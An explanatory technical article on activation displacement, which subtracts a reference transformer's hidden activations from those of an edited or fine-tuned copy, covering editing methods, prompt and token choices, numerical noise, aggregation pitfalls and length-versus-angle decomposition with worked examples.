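# Activation displacement in transformer layers: measuring how edited and fine-tuned models differ from their reference model

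## Hidden activations and the displacement between two models

A language model is a neural network that takes in a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Developers usually modify a model after its first training, either by training it further on new data or by rewriting a few of its weights (the stored numbers that determine what it computes) to change a fact. Both methods change the model's internal states on a given text as well as its output. Activation displacement is the difference between those internal states before and after the modification. To measure it, researchers run the same text through both models, record the vector each one produces at the same point, and subtract one vector from the other. They use it to find where in the network a change has taken effect, how large it is there, and whether two changes shift the internal states in the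 same direction.

### From tokens to next-token probabilities

The text first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. The number of coordinates in that vector, d, runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has two parts. Attention lets the vector of one token take in information from the tokens before it. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, is a small two-step network that works on each token's vector alone. Neither part replaces the vector. Both add to it:

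h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is one token's vector after layer ℓ, called the token's *hidden activation* at that layer. Attention adds a_ℓ to the vector in layer ℓ, and the MLP adds m_ℓ.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the *residual stream*. At any depth, it is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. What one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do remove information, by writing the negative of what they read.

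In a trained transformer, a single one of the d coordinates seldom means much by itself, because many signals have to share the same space. Elhage and colleagues estimate that, halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below hold about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates. Measurements of displacement therefore use the whole vector. Hand-built transformers can give each coordinate its own meaning, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes constructions in which exactly one layer sets each coordinate and later layers read it.

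Some recent designs don't use a fixed sum. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) and *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) both build on a scheme in which each part of a layer reads a learned, weighted mixture of earlier outputs, so layer 30 can go back to layer 3's output. In such a model, "the residual stream after layer ℓ" doesn't refer to one obvious vector, so anyone measuring displacement has to say which mixture they read. From here on, we assume the standard design, which has a single running sum.

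In that design no layer reads the stream raw. A normalisation step comes first. RMSNorm, one common form, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates,

RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

and multiplies by a learned scale. (LayerNorm, the other common form, also subtracts the mean.) Take a vector with two coordinates, (3, 4). Its root mean square is √12.5, about 3.54, so before the learned scale the result is roughly (0.85, 1.13). The vector (6, 8) gives exactly the same pair. Normalisation throws away overall length and keeps direction, which means that merely stretching a hidden activation makes no difference to the layer that reads it next. It does matter further up, because whatever later layers add is now a smaller share of a longer sum.

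After the last layer, the model normalises the activation once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With two tokens and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12.

### Fine-tuning and knowledge editing

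Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and usually more specialised dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 addition is the product of two thin matrices with 65,536 numbers in total. DoRA, a variant of LoRA, splits each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models they had already edited in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, and they describe DoRA as an attempt to come closer to what full fine-tuning can do.

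Knowledge editing tries to change individual facts in a model and leave everything else the same. For example, an editor might want the model to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball". The most common methods treat the second matrix W of an MLP as a memory. The MLP's inner activation for the subject is the key k, and the product Wk, which the MLP adds to the residual stream, is the value stored for that key. These methods edit the fact by changing W so that k maps to a different value.

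ROME (Meng, Bau et al., 2022, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*) solves in closed form for a rank-one change to one middle-layer MLP matrix. MEMIT (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*) was built to insert thousands of facts at once and spreads the weight changes over several middle layers (3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J). It first searches for a vector that produces the new answer when added to the hidden activation at the last token of the subject, then solves for weight changes that make the model produce that shift without the added vector.

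*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a constraint by projecting the weight change onto the null space of the keys for knowledge the edit should preserve, so that multiplying any of those keys by the change gives zero. The keys are estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, the method treats those up to 0.01 as zero, which makes the protection approximate. MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), instead trains small auxiliary networks to turn the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for one example into a more targeted weight update.

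### Length, cosine and the displacement vector

Comparing two models' activations takes two notions from geometry. The *length* (or norm) of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, so ‖(3, 4)‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5. The *cosine similarity* of two vectors measures how far they agree in direction, whatever their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 12 + 12 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, which means they point in nearly the same direction. The cosine is 0 for (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles, and −1 for (3, 4) and (−3, −4), which point in opposite directions.

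Now take two models. One is the *reference model*, usually the model before anyone changed it. Let x be an input text, with the choice of one token in it, and let h_ℓ(x) be the reference model's hidden activation for that token after layer ℓ. Let h′_ℓ(x) be the changed model's hidden activation at the same layer and the same token of the same text. The *displacement vector* is

δ_ℓ(x) = h′_ℓ(x) − h_ℓ(x)

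When token position matters, δ needs a subscript for position as well as one for layer, as in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). A model with 96 layers gives 1,920 displacement vectors on a text of 20 tokens.

Suppose the activation at some layer is (3, 4) in the reference model, (4, 4) in an edited copy and (3, 6) in a fine-tuned copy. The edit's displacement is (1, 0), with length 1, and the fine-tuning displacement is (0, 2), with length 2. Fine-tuning therefore moved the activation twice as far as the edit did, and the cosine of 0 between the two displacements means they are at right angles.

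### Why the two models need a common origin

Subtracting one model's activations from another's assumes that coordinate 17 in one model corresponds to coordinate 17 in the other. The architecture doesn't guarantee this. Every layer reads from the residual stream and writes to it through its own matrices, so one can rotate the entire stream, build the opposite rotation into those matrices, and get a model that computes the same function in different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* by applying a random rotation to a transformer that used a form of RMSNorm. The loss changed by much less than it varies between training runs that differ only in their random seed.

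The original model and its rotated copy produce the same text, but the displacement between their activations can be large. If the original's activation is (3, 4), a quarter turn makes the copy's (−4, 3), and subtracting the first from the second gives (−7, −1). This displacement has length 7.07, which is longer than the activation itself (length 5), even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

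Subtraction is at least as problematic for two models trained independently from different random starting weights, since they have no common axes and also differ in what they compute. Training does not treat all directions alike. Elhage and colleagues found that ordinary transformers concentrate extreme values in particular coordinates, and they tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. This doesn't make the subtraction meaningful, because Adam applies the same rule to every coordinate and so doesn't determine which one carries a given signal.

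A fine-tuned or edited model starts as an exact copy of its reference, so the two models initially share the same coordinates. Later changes are usually too small to undo that agreement, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's still makes sense. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* cites earlier work in which fine-tuned models stayed remarkably close to their pretrained weights, and other work in which certain directions tied to behaviour stayed the same between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. These findings suggest that the coordinates usually stay shared, but they don't prove it. A long, aggressive training run could in principle make the coordinates drift, and there is no clear point at which subtraction stops making sense.

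### Weight changes and steering vectors

People also subtract models weight by weight. The difference θ′ − θ, where θ stands for all the weights of the reference model and θ′ for those of the changed one, is often called a *task vector*. The argument about a common origin applies here too. In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict which classes of images a vision model had learned from, using either its raw weights or its weights minus those of the shared pretrained ancestor. Subtraction raised accuracy from 91.1 to 96.8 percent in one family of models but made no difference in another (77.88 against 77.89). Shin and colleagues note that LoRA needs no subtraction, because its low-rank product is already the weight change.

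A weight change involves no input, while a displacement vector exists only for a particular text. ROME shows the relation between the two exactly. Its update to the matrix W has the form

W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ

where k₁ is the key for the edited subject, C is a matrix that summarises which keys occur in ordinary text, and Λ is a fixed vector. Below the edited layer both models are identical, so δ is zero there. At the edited layer the MLP still receives the same input in both models and forms the same key k(x), and the only thing that differs is the product with the new matrix. The displacement at that layer is therefore

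δ_ℓ(x) = Λ · s(x), with s(x) = (C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ k(x)

and s(x) is a single number. On every prompt the displacement lies along one and the same line, and the prompt decides only how far along it and in which of the two directions. On the key k₁ itself, the formula reduces to the value the editors wanted minus the value that the old matrix returned. One weight change thus yields a large displacement on one text and next to none on another. AlphaEdit takes this to its limit, with a weight change of any size that should leave the edited MLP's output alone on all the protected keys.

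Steering vectors resemble displacement vectors even more closely, since they are also in the residual stream. Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it generates text. The vector is usually the difference between one model's activations on two kinds of prompt, such as polite and rude requests, whereas a displacement compares two models on the same prompt. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) added directions to the stream at a tenth of the token positions, each scaled to a tenth of the stream's typical length at that depth, and scored whether the added direction still pointed the same way in later layers. The score depended far more on depth than on the kind of direction. Additions made before layer two scored 0.11, and those made before layer eleven scored between 0.33 and 0.81.

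A displacement measured between two models can also be used to steer one of them. The narrow fine-tuning paper added a scaled average of δ at every token position while the fine-tuned model answered unrelated chat prompts, and the answers shifted towards the subject of the fine-tuning data.

### What counts as behaviour

"Behaviour" can mean several things, which can change independently. The most direct is the set of next-token probabilities. Researchers compare two such sets using the *KL divergence*, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the distributions p and q agree and grows as q gives low probability to tokens that are likely under p. If the reference model gives two tokens 0.5 each and the changed model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence from reference to changed model is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Reversing the order gives about 0.37, so the order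 matters, and papers differ in which one they use. Mitchell and colleagues put the unedited model first when they measure how much an edit changes the model's output on unrelated inputs, while the ROME paper puts the edited model first in a term that keeps the model's general understanding of the subject from drifting.

A second meaning is accuracy on a task, such as the share of multiple-choice questions a model answers correctly. This measure is much coarser, since probabilities can shift a good deal before any answer changes.

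The third is the success of an edit. The MEMIT paper tests whether the edit takes effect on the original prompt and on rephrasings of it, whether facts about similar subjects stay the same, and whether the text stays fluent. Even success on the original prompt has no single definition. Cheng and colleagues point out that an edit on the CounterFact dataset succeeds once the new answer is more probable than the old one, while on zsRE, a question-answering dataset, the model must produce the new answer, so the same displacement could pass one test and fail the other.

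Research on model editing gives reasons to expect a link between displacement and behaviour. MEMIT relies on the fact that a well-chosen shift of the hidden activation at a single token and layer is enough to change a model's answer. Fang and colleagues attribute the damage from repeated editing to a shift in hidden activations. After 2,000 edits to LLaMA-3 (8B), their method scored 67.9 on leaving neighbouring facts unchanged, compared with 51.6 for MEMIT and 89.5 for the unedited model. The two methods also differ in ways other than how far they move the activations, so this comparison can't establish what caused the damage.

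However, because of normalisation, a large displacement can leave a model's output unchanged. Doubling the length of the final hidden activation makes δ as long as the original activation but doesn't change any next-token probability. Other displacements of the same size change everything the model writes. The question is how much one can infer about behaviour from the size and direction of δ alone.

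## Choosing tokens, prompts and controls

The same two models can look almost identical or far apart, depending on which displacement vectors a researcher picks and how they combine them. The measurement takes six steps:

1. Fix the inputs. Choose the prompts, and the token to read in each, before looking at any result.
2. Run both models on identical token sequences, with the same chat formatting and the same padding.
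3. Record the activation at the same site in both models, meaning the same layer, the same point within that layer and the same token position.
4. Subtract the reference model's activation from the changed model's.
5. Aggregate the displacement vectors over prompts, as an average length, a mean displacement or both.
6. Compare the result with controls, which are pairs of runs or models that lack the change under study.

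### Why both models must read the same text

If each model writes its own continuation, their activations can differ because of the words as well as the weights. For example, given the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the reference model continues with "basketball" and the edited model with "baseball". At the next position, the two models are processing different words, so their activations would differ even if their weights were the same. The two effects can't be separated using the resulting vector alone.

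Activations can differ greatly between two runs of the same model because the runs are processing different text. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) compared three models with themselves, changing only the numerical precision or the batch size (how many texts the hardware processes at once). In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size left the two runs on different tokens in 25 percent of cases by the twentieth generated token. At an early layer, activations typically differed by about 0.3 percent of their length when both runs were processing the same token, and by about 100 percent when they weren't. Since the weights were identical, nearly all of the 100 percent difference comes from the text.

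The remedy is to generate the text once and feed the same tokens to both models, which researchers call teacher forcing. It still matters which model generated the text, because either model may write a continuation that the other would hardly ever produce. A careful study therefore measures δ on text from both. Differences in what the two models write on their own are changes in behaviour, which are better measured on the outputs, for example with KL divergence.

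### The site within a layer

Displacement is usually measured in the residual stream after a layer. Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, recorded the stream after every layer in models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several sampled answers to a question against each other. Since the stream is a running sum, the displacement at layer 20 combines the differences introduced by layers 1 to 20. It measures how the input to later layers has changed, but doesn't identify which layer caused the change.

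To narrow that down, one can record what a single MLP adds to the stream. Write m(h) for the output of the reference model's MLP on its input h, and m′(h′) for the output of the changed model's MLP on its own input h′. The difference splits into two parts:

m′(h′) − m(h) = [m′(h) − m(h)] + [m′(h′) − m′(h)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new weights on the old input. The second is the effect of the new input, which can be large even in a layer whose weights are unchanged. Separating the two requires an extra run in which the changed MLP receives the reference model's activation.

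The measured displacement also depends on whether activations are taken before or after normalisation. Normalisation removes a vector's overall length, so a change in length alone counts as displacement only before normalisation. The normalised displacement is therefore closer to what the next layer can act on, while the raw displacement is what stays in the residual stream. If fine-tuning has also changed the normalisation's learned scale, the normalised displacement includes that change unless one omits the scale for both models.

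Some software libraries return the embedding as entry 0 of the hidden states and apply the final normalisation to the last entry. The normalisation can make a depth profile jump at the last layer for reasons unrelated to the change under study.

### The token

The model computes its next-token prediction from the activation at the prompt's last token, so a displacement there affects the output most directly. But a knowledge edit can first change the activation at an earlier token. MEMIT targets the subject's last token, "Jordan" in the example, so at the edited layers the activation at "of", the prompt's last token, has usually barely moved. Attention carries the difference to "of" only in later layers. Measuring only the last token would therefore place the edit too late in the network. Measuring the subject token as well corrects this, but the last token is still needed to tell whether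 the edit reaches the prediction.

Averaging over all tokens avoids having to choose tokens, but it dilutes a local change. If the activation at one of 20 tokens moves by 10 and the rest stay put, the average displacement length is 0.5. The result also depends on whether averaging comes before or after the comparison. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) averaged each model's activations over the tokens of an input, then compared the averages. In that order, displacements of (3, 4) at one token and (−3, −4) at another cancel.

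### The first token

The first token needs separate treatment because in many models its activation has a far larger norm than those of other tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that this norm grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first six layers. A few coordinates account for nearly all of the increase, and researchers call their values massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the MLP of layer 2 in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. This MLP adds them to the residual stream, where they stay until the MLP of layer 31 adds values of about the same size and opposite sign.

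Massive activations depend little on the meaning of the text. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five randomly chosen tokens. In the sequence they illustrate, the first token developed massive activations and the other four did not. They traced the effect to a single coordinate of the input to one early MLP, which was 8.8 for the first token and about 1 or less for the others. They also show that once this coordinate is large, the MLP's output grows roughly with its square. Massive activations in this model reach about 400, so a fine-tune that raised the coordinate by one percent would raise an activation of that size by about 8. This small change would therefore produce a large displacement on any text.

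Rounding is a problem here too. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a single coordinate of 17,536 on the first token at layer 8 of a baseline model. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers of that size are 128 apart, so rounding alone can shift the coordinate by up to 64. The rounding error depends on the architecture, since the largest coordinate was only 378 in a version of the model with gated attention.

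Pooling the first token with the rest can hide a large shift. Ghosh and colleagues define a shift that adds up squared differences over all tokens a mask lets through, takes the square root, and divides by the same quantity for the reference activations. Suppose a text has 20 tokens. The first has length 10,000 and moves by 100, while the other 19 have length 50 and move by 10, which is 20 percent of their length. With every token in the pool, the shift is

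√(100² + 19 · 10²) / √(10,000² + 19 · 50²) ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1 percent. Without the first token it is 20 percent.

Many models require every prompt to open with the same beginning-of-text marker. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the marker's activation can't depend on anything that follows it, as *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Its displacement is therefore the same vector on every prompt, apart from rounding, and a study with 80 prompts has only one independent observation of it.

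Dropping the first position may not be enough. The same paper lists newlines, full stops, commas and words with little meaning, such as "the" and "of", among the tokens that attract a disproportionate share of attention, and massive activations often occur on such tokens. It is safer to check the length of the reference activation at every position and report extreme ones separately. Averaging each position separately also keeps the first token from dominating the others. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* does this for the first five positions.

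### The prompts

Displacement should be largest on prompts about whatever the edit or fine-tuning changed. Unrelated prompts show side effects and any shift that the change adds to all text. Both are worth measuring separately, because a single average over a mixture describes neither. If an edit moves activations by 10 on prompts about the edited fact and by 1 on other prompts, an evenly split set averages 5.5, and other splits give other values between 1 and 10. Cheng and colleagues, who measured displacement in edited and fine-tuned models, combined 40 prompts on edited facts with 40 from other tasks in their main set, and they also analysed prompts from each source separately.

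Swapping the prompt set is an easy way to see how much a conclusion depends on it. Billa replaced 290 fixed inputs with random Wikipedia sentences and got the same ranking, though the individual numbers could still have changed. Format can matter as much as topic. The activations of a model fine-tuned on chats may shift little on plain text but much more when the same words are in its chat format.

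### Average length and mean displacement

With one displacement per prompt, one can average the lengths, or average the vectors and take the length of the result. These two measures can give very different results. If two prompts have displacements (3, 4) and (−3, −4), the average length is 5, but the mean displacement is (0, 0), which has length 0. If both displacements are (3, 4), both measures equal 5.

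An identity connects the two. Write each displacement as the mean plus a remainder, δ = mean δ + r. Squaring the length gives ‖mean δ‖² + 2 (mean δ · r) + ‖r‖². The remainders average to zero, so the middle term vanishes when one averages over prompts:

mean‖δ‖² = ‖mean δ‖² + mean‖δ − mean δ‖²

The left side is the total squared movement. The right side splits it into a part that all prompts share, followed by a part that varies from prompt to prompt. For (3, 4) and (−3, −4), the identity gives 25 = 0 + 25, and for two copies of (3, 4) it gives 25 = 25 + 0. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it gives 25 = 24.5 + 0.5, so 98 percent of the squared movement is common to both.

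Cheng and colleagues average the lengths of the displacement vectors, while *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* averages the vectors themselves over 10,000 samples of ordinary text, so the two studies measure different things. If fine-tuning produces a large displacement on every prompt but in a different direction each time, the average length is large and the mean displacement is small. By contrast, Billa's distance subtracts each model's average over inputs before comparing the two models, so it doesn't detect a shift common to all inputs.

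The mean displacement is never exactly zero in practice, even when the displacements have nothing in common. Suppose n displacements have length s and unrelated directions. The squared length of their mean is the sum of all the dot products δᵢ · δⱼ, divided by n². The products of different displacements average out to about zero. What remains is each displacement's product with itself, n terms of s², so the squared length is about s²/n and the length about

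s / √n

With 80 displacements of length 5, this sampling floor is about 0.56. With 10,000 it is 0.05. A mean displacement of length 0.6 from 80 prompts is therefore hardly evidence of a shared shift, though the same number from 10,000 prompts would be. One can also correct for the floor by averaging the dot products of different prompts only, which comes to

(n ‖mean δ‖² − mean‖δ‖²) / (n − 1)

If the measured mean in the 80-prompt example has length 1, the corrected squared length is (80 − 25)/79, or about 0.70, so the corrected length is about 0.83.

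Average length has no such floor from sampling, but it has a worse problem with noise. Random errors in different directions cancel in a mean displacement as prompts accumulate, but they don't cancel in an average length, because lengths are never negative. If noise alone moves every activation by 1, the average length will be 1 whether there are 80 prompts or a million.

### Numerical noise

The simplest control for noise is to run the reference model twice and treat the second run as the changed model. The runs have to differ in some irrelevant setting, such as batch size or precision, because with identical settings and deterministic software the measured displacement is exactly zero.

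The differences come from rounding. A bfloat16 number has 7 bits for its fraction, so it rounds to within about 0.4 percent, and the order of additions can change the result. For example, bfloat16 can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, which it rounds down to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice leaves 256, but adding 1 and 1 first and then 256 gives 258. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that GPU programs add numbers in an order that depends partly on the size of the input, so a text can get different activations depending on how many others share its batch. These small errors carry through later layers.

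Khatri measured the result at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the median distance between activations from two runs of the same model that differ only in batch size, as a fraction of the activation's norm.

| Model | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3% | 0.17% | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 0.13% | 0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.49% | overflow | 0.00005% |

Float16 has three more fraction bits than bfloat16, and its noise is about eight times smaller, as expected from 2³ = 8. However, float16 can't represent values above 65,504, and Gemma's activations exceeded that limit and became unusable. The two zeros for float32 come from a larger GPU than the rest of the table, so they may not hold on other hardware.

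In bfloat16, changing the batch size alone can produce a relative displacement of around 1 percent. Fine-tuning often moves activations much further than that, but a small edit may not when the prompt is unrelated to it. Noise also inflates the measured displacement. If the true displacement is 1 percent and the noise is 1 percent at right angles to it, the measured displacement is about 1.4 percent.

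Using the same batch size for both models helps but doesn't remove the problem, because rounding depends on the values being rounded, and these differ between models with different weights. Khatri found that, at the same batch size, Gemma's bfloat16 activations differed from its float32 activations by 0.44 percent, almost as much as they shifted when the batch size changed. The best remedy is to run both models in float32, if they fit in memory.

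Khatri's noise had no systematic direction, so it should largely average out of a mean displacement. But it was largest along the directions in which the activations themselves vary most, so restricting the measurement to those directions would not remove it.

The same noise also affects the output. It changed the first generated token in 2.1 percent of Khatri's bfloat16 cases, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that accuracy in that format varied significantly between settings. Any comparison of displacement with behaviour therefore has noise in both measurements.

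### Other seeds, other data and other prompts

A second fine-tune on the same data with a different random seed shows how much of a displacement is specific to one training run. The seed usually sets the order of the examples and, for LoRA, the random starting values of the added weights. The comparison should cover the directions of the two runs' displacement vectors as well as their lengths. If the vectors are (3, 4) and (4, 3), the runs largely agree. Vectors of (3, 4) and (−4, 3) also have equal lengths, but they are perpendicular.

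Repeating a training run with the same seed may not give the same model. Khatri cites earlier studies in which low-level hardware and software differences during training caused about as much variation as a new seed. Ghosh and colleagues trained with two seeds. Billa used three seeds for two of the 15 models and found the same ordering of training objectives each time. Two or three seeds can reveal a large instability, but they are too few to estimate the spread with any precision.

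Varying the seed doesn't show whether the content of the training data matters, because almost any fine-tuning will move activations somewhat. Suppose a model fine-tuned on medical texts has moved by 12. Attributing this to the medical content requires a second fine-tune on unrelated texts, with the same number of tokens and steps, the same learning rate and preferably the same format. If the second fine-tune moves the activations by 10, most of the 12 may have little to do with the subject. The displacements should also be compared by direction, because two of similar length can be very different changes. If displacements of length 12 and 10 are at right angles, their endpoints are 15.6 apart. For a knowledge edit, the equivalent control is to edit a different fact with the same method.

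Resampling the prompts estimates how much a measure depends on which prompts were chosen. With 80 prompts, for example, one draws 80 with replacement, recomputes the measure, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results form a confidence interval. One should draw whole prompts rather than individual tokens, because tokens in the same text share context and so aren't independent. Paraphrases of the same fact should also be drawn as a group.

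This works well for average lengths but poorly for the length of a mean displacement. That length is always positive, so its interval will exclude zero even if the displacements share no direction. A better test is to flip the sign of each prompt's displacement at random and recompute the mean many times, which shows how long the mean gets when there is no shared direction. In the example of 80 displacements of length 5, the results would cluster around 0.56. Neither method measures variation across seeds. An interval over prompts from one fine-tuned model describes only that model, even if the interval is narrow.

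### Neighbouring layers

Studies usually plot displacement against depth, and a curve over 32 layers looks like 32 measurements. It contains much less information than that. Subtracting the two models' residual streams gives

δ_ℓ = δ_(ℓ−1) + Δa_ℓ + Δm_ℓ

where Δa_ℓ and Δm_ℓ are the differences between the models in what attention and the MLP add at layer ℓ. Each layer starts with the whole displacement of the one before. If δ has length 5 and the next layer adds a difference of length 0.5, the cosine between the old and new displacement is at least 0.995, whatever direction the addition takes.

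Massive activations are an extreme case. In Llama 2 7B, the values that layers between the second and the thirty-first add to the affected coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the values already there. If fine-tuning changes what the MLP of layer 2 writes into one of those coordinates, nearly the same difference will appear in almost 30 consecutive layers, so those layers are not separate confirmations of the change.

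One model's curve may lie above another's at every layer because of a single early difference, so a test that treats layers as independent will greatly overstate confidence. Resampling avoids this problem as long as each draw keeps all the layers of a prompt together, which preserves the dependence between them. The increments Δa_ℓ and Δm_ℓ show where a difference arises better than the running total does. The increments aren't fully independent either, since each layer computes its own from an input that earlier layers have already displaced.

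## Measuring how far activations move

### Three measures of magnitude

The simplest measure of how far an activation has moved is ‖δ‖, the length of its displacement vector. The units of this length have no fixed meaning across models or layers, but it works for comparing two changes at the same layer of the same model, such as an edit that moves an activation by 5 and a fine-tune that moves it by 12.

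To compare layers, one divides by the length of the reference activation. The result is the *relative magnitude*,

r = ‖δ‖ / ‖h‖

An r of 0.1 means that the activation has moved by a tenth of its length in the reference model. The value depends on which model is the reference. If fine-tuning doubles an activation's length without turning it, r is 1 relative to the original model but 0.5 relative to the fine-tuned one. The order of averaging also affects the result. Suppose two prompts' activations have lengths 100 and 20, and each moves by 10. The ratios are 10 and 50 percent, which average 30 percent, but dividing the average movement by the average length gives 10/60, or about 17 percent. Averaging the ratios gives more weight to prompts with short activations.

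The third measure divides by the square root of the number of coordinates,

‖δ‖ / √d

which is the root mean square movement of a single coordinate. It allows comparisons between models of different width. If every coordinate moves by 0.1, the displacement has length 3.2 in a model with 1,024 coordinates and 6.4 in one with 4,096, but both give 0.1 per coordinate. The issue comes up in studies like that of Ghosh and colleagues, whose models range from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Dividing by √d corrects only for width, however. If one model's activations are ten times as long as another's at the same width, its displacements will probably be longer as well, and only the relative magnitude takes this into account. The relative magnitude needs no correction for width, because √d would cancel from the top and bottom of the fraction.

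### Activation norms grow with depth

Absolute displacement lengths are hard to compare across layers because activations get longer in later layers. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the norm of the residual stream grows by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analyses.

The growth follows from the way layers write to the stream. If a layer adds a vector u to the activation h, the new squared length is

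‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h · u + ‖u‖²

The stream gets shorter only if u points against h strongly enough that the middle term outweighs the last one. Adding a vector of length 10 to an activation of length 50 gives a length of about 51 if the two are at right angles, and 60 if they point in the same direction. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that early in training, when layers write roughly in the direction of the original embedding, the norm can grow almost linearly with the number of layers. Layers can also learn to write longer vectors as the stream gets longer, which makes the growth compound. If each layer lengthens the stream by 5 percent, it will be almost five times as long after 32 layers.

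*LayerRoPE* (2026) describes two designs that limit the growth. LayerNorm Scaling multiplies the normalised input of layer ℓ by 1/√(ℓ+1), which is a quarter at layer 15. Peri-Norm normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream. The shape of an absolute depth profile therefore depends on both the architecture and the change under study.

Suppose the displacement has length 5 at an early layer, where the reference activation has length 50, and length 20 at a late layer, where the reference activation has length 400. The absolute curve rises from 5 to 20, while the relative curve falls from 10 percent to 5 percent. Anyone who sees only the absolute curve would conclude that the change is concentrated late in the model, although the late activations have moved by a smaller share of their length.

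The relative curve can mislead as well. If the displacement of 5 stayed exactly the same through all later layers while the reference activation grew from 50 to 400, the relative magnitude would fall from 10 percent to 1.25 percent. It would look as if later layers had undone the change, when in fact they had removed none of it and had only added other material on top. It is best to plot both curves, together with the norm of the reference activation. (Why the displacement itself tends to grow with depth is a separate question.)

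### Splitting a displacement into length and angle

An activation can move by getting longer or shorter, by turning, or both. To separate the two, expand the squared length of the displacement:

‖δ‖² = ‖h′ − h‖² = ‖h′‖² + ‖h‖² − 2 h · h′

By the definition of cosine similarity, h · h′ equals ‖h‖ ‖h′‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two activations. Substituting this, then subtracting and adding 2 ‖h‖ ‖h′‖, gives

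‖δ‖² = (‖h′‖ − ‖h‖)² + 2 ‖h‖ ‖h′‖ (1 − cos θ)

The first term depends only on the two lengths, and the second is zero when the directions agree. For example, if h = (3, 4) and h′ = (8, 6), the lengths are 5 and 10 and the cosine is 0.96. The displacement is (5, 2), whose squared length is 29. The first term is (10 − 5)² = 25 and the second is 2 · 5 · 10 · 0.04 = 4, so 86 percent of the squared displacement comes from the change in length.

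Dividing by ‖h‖² turns this into a formula for the relative magnitude. If ρ = ‖h′‖/‖h‖ is the ratio of the two lengths, then

r² = (ρ − 1)² + 2ρ (1 − cos θ)

When the length stays the same (ρ = 1), a relative magnitude of 10 percent corresponds to a cosine of 0.995 between the two activations, or an angle of 5.7 degrees. The displacement can therefore be sizeable even when the cosine is close to 1.

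RMSNorm removes the length term completely. It rescales both activations to length √d, so before the learned scale the squared distance between them is

2d (1 − cos θ)

In the example, with d = 2, that is 0.16. The learned scale then multiplies each coordinate by its own factor, which can change the angle. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so with LayerNorm one has to compute θ from the centred vectors. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that length therefore hardly matters while a model processes text, but that it matters during training because it affects the gradients.

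A change in length can still become a change in angle in later layers. If the reference activation is (5, 0) and the changed one is (10, 0), normalisation makes them identical, so the next layer adds the same vector to both, say (0, 1). The activations are then (5, 1) and (10, 1). The displacement is still (5, 0), but the two activations now point 5.6 degrees apart, because the same addition turns a short vector further than a long one. The layer cannot correct for this, since normalisation has discarded the length of each token's activation. As *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* explains, a layer can match the size of its output to the residual stream only on average across tokens.

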